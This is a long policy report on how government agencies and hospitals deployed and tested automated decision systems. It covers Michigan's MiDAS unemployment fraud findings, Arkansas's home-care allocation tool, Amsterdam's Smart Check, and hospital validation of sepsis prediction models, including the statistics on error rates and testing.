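Michigan's unemployment insurance agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after state unemployment had peaked at 15.3%, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The state's Auditor General also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had collected no fraud penalties for over three years. The agency hired a consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, to manage a new computer project, and a software company, FAST Enterprises, to adapt its off-the-shelf product. They produced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS.

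In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five claimants, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan said MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system ran on logic trees, or branching if-then rules, which the agency wrote and FAST coded.

When the wages an employer reported did not match what a claimant had reported, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post, and if she missed the deadline, the system recorded that she had knowingly lied to get benefits. Certain multiple-choice answers produced the same finding, even if she also stated that she had not meant to give false information. MiDAS had no means of assessing intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake.

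MiDAS usually made its findings at night. It then generated two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, along with a bill for the overpayment and a penalty of two to four times that amount. The claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, the system sent a demand with interest, and if she did not pay, it intercepted her state and federal tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages.

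Some of the mismatches came from a practice called income spreading. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week. CSG had recommended that, if the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures, earnings be divided evenly across the quarter. Suppose a welder earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining eight. Her employer reports $6,500. Spread over 13 weeks, this looks like $500 a week, including the eight weeks for which she truthfully reported no income.

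Justia's summary of the appeal ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) describes a cruder rule, under which MiDAS automatically found fraud whenever someone reported no income for any week of a quarter in which they had earned some. The appeal court assumed that the claimants' allegations were true. Bad data may have added to the errors. Government Technology reported signs of faults in the records the agency had moved from its 30-year-old mainframe, but officials would neither confirm nor deny the faults.

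### What the 93% error rate measures

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in under two years, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state re-examined 22,427 of the cases that the computer had decided alone, and 93% of the findings were wrong, as the Associated Press (2017) reported. A larger review followed, of cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results, from which the last column follows:

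| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The 70% and 93% figures therefore do not measure how many people had received the right amount. Without a finding of fraud, these people owed only the overpayment and no penalty. For Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff in the federal lawsuit, the alleged overpayment was $7,095 and the penalty was $28,380.

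The second row of the table suggests that adding a human doesn't solve the problem. Investigators handled those cases after the computer flagged them, and the state still reversed 44%. The Cahoo ruling suggests this is because staff who made fraud findings used the same logic trees as the software. An employee who must find fraud whenever a questionnaire goes unanswered has little to add. The drop from 85% to 44% doesn't reliably measure what the investigators contributed, since the agency may have sent them stronger cases.

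It could also be hard to tell whether a human had been involved at all. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk. But the system's log marked the decisive steps as "batch", its term for automatic changes. Those steps took place within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

### The warnings Michigan ignored

Lack of expertise does not explain MiDAS very well. CSG, the agency's consultant, had advised having the software recommend a decision and an examiner review it. But CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, and it suggested removing some of the innocent answers from the questionnaire. The agency still ended up with a harsher system than CSG had proposed. Its new questionnaire gave claimants no facts about the accusation and did not warn them that failing to respond would count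 as guilt.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded". In a later ruling that mentions Geskey, also titled *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the agency's forms did not adequately tell people that it was accusing them of fraud.

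The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, turned off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. A month later, the US Department of Labor warned her that an automated system could not lawfully make such findings. She replied that her staff had searched the regulations and found no such limit. The department formally ruled against the agency that November.

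### Two seized tax refunds and a $20 million settlement

Grant Bauserman drew unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014, the state unemployment agency told him he had committed fraud and owed $19,910. He protested on time through its website. His case went to the state's hearing office, which sent it back to the agency. In June 2015, the agency took his tax refund anyway. That September, it finally read what he had submitted, concluded that he had been eligible all along, and declared its earlier findings "null and void".

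Teddy Broe did not protest in time because the notices went to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. The agency took his tax refunds too, and later reversed its decision. Both men eventually got their money back but still sued for damages, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

Carr reports that some people accused of fraud through MiDAS lost their homes to foreclosure or went bankrupt, and that some still failed credit checks years later. The state refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR (2017).

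The agency argued that Bauserman and Broe could not claim damages because other remedies existed. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument 4–3. It held that people can sue the state for money when it violates their rights under Michigan's constitution, unless the constitution assigns enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. Justices Viviano and Zahra dissented because they thought only the legislature should create such a right. Justice Clement dissented separately and would have refused damages under an earlier test that let courts allow them in some cases.

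The state agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval on January 29, 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,200 people shared the money (Bridge Michigan, 2024), an average of roughly $6,250 each before legal fees. By its own account, the agency had wrongly accused about 40,000 people. Most of them were not eligible because the settlement covered only those who had paid money or lost a tax refund without a chance to defend themselves (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023).

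In the federal lawsuit, an appeal court sharply criticised MiDAS in 2023 but ruled that the agency's leaders need not face a jury, as reported by Ferguson (2023) in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*. At an earlier stage, the vendors, FAST and CSG, had argued that the agency alone controlled the rules. The trial judge still let the claims against them proceed because they had worked so closely with the agency in building and managing MiDAS.

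### Arkansas: 23 groups and no one to explain them

Before 2013, a nurse from the Arkansas Department of Human Services visited each disabled or elderly person, asked about 30 questions, and decided how many hours of help they needed each week with things like bathing and dressing. From 2013 the nurse asked more than 280 questions but still chose the hours. In January 2016 the department gave that decision to software, which used the answers to place each person in one of 23 "resource utilization groups", or RUGs, each with a fixed number of hours. These details come from *ARChoices*, a guide for beneficiaries by the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyers who fought the system. It shares its name with the state's home-care programme, which is part of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes.

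When a system allocates care by group, two people with nearly identical needs can be placed in different groups and receive quite different amounts of care. The nurse who has just seen both of them cannot correct the difference.

In May 2016 the department found that 47% of beneficiaries, or about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Officials said that many others had gained hours, but gave no figures for the size of the gains or losses, so nobody could work out whether the programme had shrunk overall. Most of the roughly 100 people who went to Legal Aid had been receiving 40 hours a week or more, and had lost between 20% and 60% of those hours. People who seek a lawyer are likely to be among the worst hit, so these cuts were probably larger than average. The plaintiffs in a state lawsuit alleged an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

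The case for some kind of standard tool was reasonable. Arkansas argued that nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism, although beneficiaries pointed out that it had no evidence of this. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who designed the method, defends it in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an article carried by the university's IHPI. He was not troubled that most people could not follow the calculation, saying, "My washing machine isn't simple." He argues that studies support the method and that it helps a state share out a limited budget.

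But Fries called the way Arkansas introduced the system "really stupid". The state did not follow his advice to keep existing beneficiaries' hours the same, or at least change them gradually, and to give staff some room to adjust the results.

The state's version of the tool also contained mistakes. The Markup (2020) reported that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. The beneficiaries' advocates discovered this during the litigation. In a federal trial, the department's software and the founder of the RUGs method produced different results for the same person.

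According to Legal Aid, Craig Cloud, who directed the division in charge, and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody at the department who could explain it. The nurses couldn't explain it either. The department admitted that it had lost the data it had used to set each group's hours. A programmer could in principle find the diabetes error by comparing the code with Fries's method, but without the data nobody could establish whether a group's hours were enough to live on.

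The courts stopped the tool because of inadequate notice, which had little to do with its accuracy. In October 2016 a federal judge ruled that a notice to a 90-year-old woman did not adequately explain why she was losing hours, and the department rewrote its notices, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts*. In May 2018 a state judge barred the department from using RUGs for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly, because its public notice of the new rule had not mentioned the nature and significance of the change, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*.

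Arkansas could not return to relying on nurses' judgement because the federal agency that oversees Medicaid said it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool*. In 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a further lawsuit over improper cuts and to change its procedures, Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023) reported.

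### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted to find errors and fraud in welfare applications before it paid benefits. Its model, Smart Check, gave every applicant a risk score, and applications with high scores went to an investigator. The model could not refuse anyone benefits. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by Guo, Geiger and Braun, follows the project from design to cancellation. It was a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and the city gave the reporters access to the model.

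Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so an analyst can see how much each fact about a person raised or lowered the score. Its 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, previous applications for benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, age and nationality, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

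Although the model left out nationality, its first version wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than other applicants. The city found this by comparing false positive rates, the share of honest applicants in each group whom the model flagged. The training data may explain the difference, because caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate and the model learned from cases that reflected their suspicions. The city's team then reweighted the data, making some past cases count for more and others for less. This largely removed the difference on the historical data.

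In 2023, the city then piloted Smart Check on real applications for about three months. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch nationals and women now more likely to be wrongly flagged. Smart Check also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at choosing them. The city ended the project that November and went back to relying on its caseworkers. It had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

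In a pilot of this size, chance alone can make error rates differ between groups. As an invented example, suppose a model wrongly flags exactly 20% of honest applicants in each of two groups, and a pilot includes 200 honest people from each. The measured rates will still differ by more than four percentage points about a third of the time, and by more than eight points about one time in twenty. To detect a small bias, a city would have to run the pilot for longer and expose more applicants to a model it does not yet trust. Amsterdam also had a second reason to stop, because the model was no better than the people it was supposed to assist.

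The city's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed Smart Check. Its members objected to the city treating applicants as suspects at all, a concern that no bias test could settle.

Rotterdam had been much less cautious than Amsterdam. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model with 315 inputs, including age, gender and Dutch language skills, to rank people already on welfare for investigation. Constantaras, Geiger, Braun and colleagues obtained the model and described it in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). Both are large cities, so they differ mainly in what each chose to test and to leave out.

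### Size, money and expertise

The state agencies in Michigan (about ten million people) and Arkansas (about three million) did more harm than Amsterdam (fewer than one million), which suggests that harm does not come mainly from small deployers. The state agencies did more damage than a small one could have because a single mistake in the rules applied to everyone in the state. Michigan's MiDAS system produced about 40,000 false accusations in two years, while a town clerk who misjudged every fraud case for that long might harm a few dozen people.

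The Arkansas case supports the idea that deployers do harm when they lack the expertise to test. The department ran a programme for more than 8,000 people, but its leaders could not explain the programme's central calculation. They could have tested the software by sending a few dozen assessments to the method's designer and comparing his results with the software's. They had the budget to hire a vendor but lacked someone who knew what to ask of it.

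The Michigan case provides much less support for the argument that agencies need more expertise, because the agency received good advice and rejected it. More expertise would have helped only if the experts had been able to overrule the director.

Amsterdam's approach is harder for smaller places to imitate. The city spent over half a million euros before concluding that it should not use a model. A town with a few hundred welfare recipients could not afford that and would have too few past cases to train a model on. Such a town would presumably buy a finished product and depend on whatever testing the vendor had done.

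None of these systems came from a frontier developer or needed a general-purpose model. MiDAS and the Arkansas tool could have run on 1990s computers, and a law that applies only above a certain amount of computing power would not have covered any of the systems.

### Would notice and appeal have done more than testing?

Some lawyers would say that the technology is a distraction, because Michigan took people's money without telling them why or hearing their side, which would have been wrong even if a clerk had done it by hand. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that the right to a hearing before the state takes someone's property was already clearly established when MiDAS was running.

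The case for hearings is practical as well as legal. The claimant is usually the only one who knows why two records disagree. Mendyk admitted that she had reported the wrong wages but maintained that it was a mistake, and no test of the software could have shown whether it was a mistake or fraud. Even if Michigan had tested MiDAS and reduced its error rate to 5%, the 40,195 computer-decided findings in the state's review would still have included about 2,000 false accusations, and each person falsely accused would have needed a hearing.

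The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron uses the term "technological due process" for the principle that people should be able to understand what an automated system has done to them and have a meaningful way to challenge it.

Michigan's claimants did have a right to appeal, which is a problem for this argument. The state's figures show that 4,955 fraud cases ended through appeals and 62,784 were never appealed, so only about 7% were resolved on appeal. A state audit found that the agency's fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Many more people would presumably have appealed if they had known how often judges overturned these findings.

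More appeals would have added to the backlog of cases waiting for a judge, which passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). An appeal also did not necessarily stop the agency from collecting. It took Bauserman's refund six months after he had protested.

Appeals failed in Idaho for another reason. Around 2011 the state introduced a home-care formula it had built itself, and some people's budgets fell by as much as 42%. Officials refused to disclose the formula, claiming it was a trade secret. Richard Eppink of the ACLU of Idaho, which sued the state, called the appeals "really meaningless", because the officials who heard them did not feel qualified to question the result. Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* notes that even a successful appeal leaves the algorithm unchanged, so the next person has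 to appeal against the same error.

Michigan could also have tested its system with little effort. A supervisor could have picked ten of the computer's first fraud findings at random and asked an experienced examiner to decide each case from scratch. With a true error rate of 93%, there is a better than 99% chance that at least seven of the ten findings would have been wrong. A small police department struggles to validate face recognition because proving that errors are rare takes hundreds of cases, but even a very small deployer can check the ten or so needed to find out that a system is terrible.

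Which safeguard would have prevented more harm depends on who could notice the error. In Michigan, the claimant could, because she knew when she had worked and what she had meant by her answers. A rule against collecting money until an employee had heard from her would have prevented most of the financial damage, even with the same bad logic trees. In Arkansas, finding the error required access to the code. A woman with cerebral palsy could tell that her new hours of care were too few, but she could not have learned from an ordinary notice that the vendor had mishandled her diagnosis.

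Arkansas had one protection that would have helped Michigan's claimants. A beneficiary who appealed within ten days kept her previous hours of care until the hearing. Legal Aid warned its clients that they would owe the state for the extra care if they lost, which must have deterred some of them. Still, an appeal that delays the cut gives the agency a reason to deal with the case quickly.

### Newer systems

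After MiDAS, Michigan changed its law to prohibit fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was later sued because, during the pandemic, it ordered people to repay benefits before determining whether they had protested or appealed in time, according to its *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024). In May 2025, a judge approved a $55 million settlement affecting more than 23,000 workers, according to the agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025). That is more than twice what the state paid to settle Bauserman's case. The new law would not have prevented the problem, which was that the agency collected too early rather than how it detected the overpayments.

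On November 9, 2026, Michigan replaced MiDAS with a system called MiUI, more than a year later than planned. The agency had chosen Deloitte to build it (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system*, 2022). State leaders want to automate routine steps so that staff have more time for complicated claims (Briscoe, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, 2026). That is sensible if the software recognises which claims are complicated, but MiDAS treated an unanswered questionnaire as a simple case.

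Deloitte also built Tennessee's Medicaid eligibility system. In August 2024, in *A.M.C. v. Smith*, a federal judge ruled that the state had unlawfully ended people's coverage, in part because it had not considered every category under which they might still qualify. A company that supplies many states can quickly spread both corrections and mistakes, so the terms a state can demand in its contract matter a good deal.

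Counties have less control than either. In ten states, including California, Colorado and New York, county offices run food assistance, but they generally use software and rules that the state has chosen. In the mid-2000s, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, which prevented some pregnant women from getting Medicaid. A caseworker in a small Colorado county might have noticed that something was wrong, but could not have changed the code.

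Sometimes a county chooses the method itself, as in Michigan, where Washtenaw County's mental health agency introduced a new way of calculating care budgets. Five people with developmental disabilities sued the county and the state over the change to their budgets. In 2020 a federal appeal court allowed the case to go ahead, according to *How Automated Benefits Determinations Violate Disabled People's Constitutional Due Process Rights* (2021), by the disability-rights group DREDF. The court did not decide whether the budgets were too low.

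Medicaid work requirements will soon be the next large test of these systems. A federal law of July 2025 requires states that expanded Medicaid to check that many adults work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month. The requirement starts in January 2027, unless a state begins earlier or obtains an extension. States will want to use wage records, which often cover a whole quarter. A system that spreads those wages evenly across the months could wrongly show that someone worked in a month when she did not, or that she fell short in a month when she worked full time. The law gives people 30 days to respond to a notice before they lose coverage, three times as long as online claimants had under MiDAS, but the extra time won't help people who never see the notice.

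## How hospitals and clinics test the predictive models they buy

Most of the evidence on how hospitals test AI comes from a yearly national survey, so it depends less on lawsuits and news reports than the evidence on police departments and benefits agencies. The survey covers predictive models, which turn a patient's records into a score, such as the risk of developing a dangerous infection or returning to hospital within a month. Hospitals usually get these models from the vendor of their electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' charts.

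### What hospitals report

The American Hospital Association sends the survey to the chief executive of every US hospital and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's health software complete it. The response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Researchers weight the answers so that the respondents resemble all hospitals in size, ownership, location and a few other traits. Weighting cannot correct for hospitals that skipped the survey because they lacked the staff to complete it, and those hospitals may also lack the staff to test a model.

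Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed 2023 survey answers from 2,425 hospitals and found that about 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). A federal brief on the 2024 answers, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), gives much higher figures of 82% for accuracy testing and 74% for bias testing.

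Most of this apparent improvement comes from a change of measure. The survey asks what share of a hospital's models someone has tested, with answers from "all" to "none". The 82% includes every hospital that has tested at least a few of its models, so a hospital that runs ten and has tested one of them counts. Nong's figures are close to the brief's 2023 figures for hospitals that tested all or most of their models:

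| Hospitals that use predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested any model for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested any model for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

Testing became more thorough that year, by 8 points for accuracy and 13 for bias, but hardly any hospitals started testing for the first time.

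In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether anyone had tested their hospital's models for accuracy. If they are part of the same total as the 82% who reported such testing, as the brief's notes imply, only about 3% reported no testing. The "don't know" answers are worrying because the respondent is usually the hospital's head of IT.

The survey also doesn't define "evaluated". A hospital could answer yes whether it compared thousands of scores with patients' outcomes or only looked briefly at a vendor's dashboard. The question covers tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a 20-bed hospital can answer yes if its parent company tested the model mostly on patients at a big-city hospital.

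### Which hospitals test least

The brief's appendix breaks down the 2024 answers by type of hospital. It does not label its measure, but the rates average about 71% for accuracy, so they almost certainly refer to all or most models. Critical access hospitals are very small and mostly rural, with at most about 25 beds.

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive models | Tests for accuracy | Tests for bias | Monitors after launch |
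|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Leading EHR vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Other EHR vendors | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The last three columns are shares of the hospitals that use predictive models. Whether a hospital belongs to a system matters far more than its size. The smallest and largest hospitals differ by only nine points on accuracy testing, while the gap between independent hospitals and those in systems was 35 points in 2024. That gap grew from 22 points the year before because hospitals in systems tested more and independent hospitals did not. These figures do not fully separate the two factors, since independent hospitals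 are often small.

Money and expertise probably explain part of this gap. Hospitals with high operating margins and those that built their own models were more likely to test locally, according to Healthcare Dive's report on Nong's study. Nong pointed out that poorer hospitals buy off-the-shelf models, often designed around patients quite unlike their own. Hospitals were also more likely to test models that predict inpatients' health outcomes than models for billing or outpatient follow-up, perhaps because they saw the latter as less risky.

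### Less testing, but also less use

Independent hospitals that use predictive models are less likely to test them than hospitals in systems, but fewer independent hospitals use any. The share of hospitals running largely untested models is therefore about the same in both groups. Among independent hospitals, 37% use predictive models, and 59% of those users have not tested most of their models for accuracy or don't know whether they have. That is about 22% of all independent hospitals. Among hospitals in systems, 86% use models and 24% of those users have not tested most of them or don't know, which is about 21% of all system hospitals. For bias testing, the equivalent shares are about 26% of independent hospitals and 33% of system hospitals.

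More than two thirds of hospitals belong to systems, so most of the hospitals running largely untested models do too. This is evidence against the idea that small deployers account for most of the risk from untested models. The survey can't show whether patients are equally safe in system and independent hospitals, because it didn't measure how many patients each model scores or how much doctors rely on the scores.

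Critical access hospitals, other rural hospitals and those in deprived areas were less likely to use predictive models in 2023, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Nong and her colleagues were concerned that patients at these hospitals might miss out. How much they miss depends on how well the model works, and a hospital loses nothing by not installing a bad one.

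### Michigan tests a sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading vendor of electronic health record software, released a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Sepsis developed in 2,552 of these stays. At the alert setting they studied, the model caught 33% of these cases (its sensitivity) and missed the other 1,709. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays. Only 843 of these involved sepsis,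 so doctors would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one who had it. Of the patients with sepsis whom the model caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. The rest had, so their alerts gave doctors little information they were not already acting on.

The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

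The two results differed mainly because Epic and the Michigan team counted sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that such a model learns to predict sepsis that clinicians have already recognised. His team used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened.

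Across external validations, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital that relied on any one of these studies could have badly misjudged how well the model would work on its own patients.

### What has changed since 2021

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method and trains on each customer's own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It beat the first version at every site. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at these sites, and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers set the alert threshold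 at each so that the model caught 60% of the cases it could score:

| Health system | AUC | Threshold (score of 0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases too early to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

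The most practical reason to test a model locally is to choose the right threshold. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases, and its doctors would have seen no sign of this on the screen.

The last column covers patients who already met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival, before the hospital had a blood count for them. Epic advises against using the model's scores at that stage, so the researchers left these patients out. At Michigan, the model could therefore warn of only about 42% of all sepsis cases in advance (60% of the 70% left after this exclusion).

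Most alerts were still false, and the study was not designed to show whether the model saves lives. It also did not test the model without local training, since all four systems had trained it on their own patients. An audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no large differences beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group.

Epic told the researchers in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second version of its model, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. All four health systems in the study had used the first version for live alerts before replacing it. Michigan replaced it in November 2024, more than three years after the university's own researchers had published their findings. The hospital may have had good reasons for the delay, such as the lack of a better option, but being able to test the model did not lead it to drop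 the model quickly.

Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, was more cautious. It ran the second version for five and a half months with the scores hidden from clinicians, then compared the scores with what had happened to the patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis is used, so a vendor could honestly quote any of these figures.

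The model did about as well at the system's two critical access hospitals (0.89) as at its academic ones (0.88) when judged by the definition it was trained on. That is encouraging for small hospitals, but these two had help that an independent hospital lacks, because their system had trained the model on about 250,000 past visits. At the rate they saw patients during the study, either hospital would need around twenty years to collect that many alone. A smaller training set might be enough, but neither study tests how small it can be.

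### Sixty cases a year

An independent hospital that wants to repeat Michigan's test faces a shortage of cases. If a hospital has *n* patients with sepsis and the model catches a share *p* of them, the 95% margin of error on that share is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a hospital has 60 sepsis cases a year and the model catches 20 of them, its measured sensitivity is 33%, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The true sensitivity could be anywhere from 21% to 45%. Michigan had 2,552 cases, so its margin was less than two points.

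Estimates for subgroups are much less precise. If ten of the 60 patients are Black and the model also catches about a third of them, the margin of error is about 29 points, which gives a range from 4% to 62%. The formula is unreliable for numbers this small, but a better one still gives a range from about 11% to 60% if the model catches three of the ten. The hospital could report that it had tested for bias without knowing whether the model was biased.

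Sixty cases is a realistic number for a small hospital. The two Massachusetts critical access hospitals together had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months under the broadest of the three definitions, or about 110 a year each. Under the other two definitions they had 31 and 19 cases, or roughly 34 and 20 a year each. A small hospital's choice of definition can determine whether it has enough cases to test a model.

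More money would not remove this limit. A grant could pay for an analyst and for doctors to review charts, but it would not bring in more patients with sepsis. To reduce the margin of error to five points, the hospital would need about 340 cases. Collecting them would take nearly six years, and Epic replaced its model after four. Running the model on old records would help if the vendor allowed it, but the hospital's equipment, staff and record-keeping may have changed since those records were made.

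A small hospital can still learn some useful things on its own. If a vendor promises that the model catches 80% of cases and it catches 20 of the first 60, chance cannot explain the difference. A few cases are enough to reveal a terrible model, as with Michigan's unemployment system. False alarms are also easier to measure than missed cases because there are more of them. If 12% of alerts are correct, as in the 2021 study, a hospital whose model catches 20 cases a year will see about 167 alerts, enough to estimate the share of correct ones to within about five points. The hospital will therefore have a fairly good estimate of how much of its nurses' time the model wastes, but a much weaker one of how many patients the model misses.

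Staff can collect some of this evidence as they work by recording each time they overrule the software. Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, has such records from a pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. Reviewers approved more than half of the requests the software had not approved. The figures show how much patients depended on human review, though not who was right in each case.

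### Pooling cases between hospitals

Ten hospitals with 60 cases each would have 600 in total. At 33% sensitivity, combining them would cut the margin of error from 12 points to about four, and the margin for a subgroup of 100 patients would be about nine points instead of 29. Hospitals can do this without sending patient records to one another. In Wong and Currey's study, four health systems each analysed their own data by the same method, and the researchers then combined the results. All four are large organisations with their own researchers, so small hospitals would need someone else to write the analysis and help them run it.

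Pooling works best when the hospitals are alike. If a model caught 20% of cases at five hospitals and 46% at the other five, the pooled figure would be a precise 33% but wrong for all ten. The differences in the table above suggest this is a real risk. A sensible pool would group hospitals of similar size that use the same version of the model, the same definition of sepsis and similar laboratory routines. Each hospital could then check whether its own 60 cases looked very different from the group's. This check would reveal a hospital where the model had failed completely, but probably not one where it was ten points worse than average.

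Health systems already test models for their member hospitals, which may be why a hospital's independence matters more than its size in the survey. The two Massachusetts hospitals had too few cases for a precise test, but the organisation they belonged to had thousands.

### Ambient scribes and clinics

The most common use of AI in hospitals is the ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) used the next round of the same survey (2,203 hospitals, with a 55% response rate). It found that 73% of hospitals used an ambient scribe in 2025, and 77% used some kind of generative AI, which produces text or other content rather than a score.

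Use of tools built into the EHR nearly doubled in a year, from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The 2024 figure covered only these tools, so it isn't comparable with the broader figure for 2025.

Small hospitals have kept up better with generative AI than with predictive models. After allowing for other differences, critical access hospitals were eight percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive models, but not significantly less likely to use generative AI. One reason may be that an AI scribe needs little connection to the hospital's existing data.

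Testing may not have kept pace with adoption. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found that about a third of hospitals with predictive models had not tested most of them for accuracy or bias, or monitored them after launch. These hospitals were less likely than others to be early adopters of generative AI in 2024, but they still made up nearly a quarter of the early adopters that had predictive models. Their record with those models is only indirect evidence of how they check an AI scribe.

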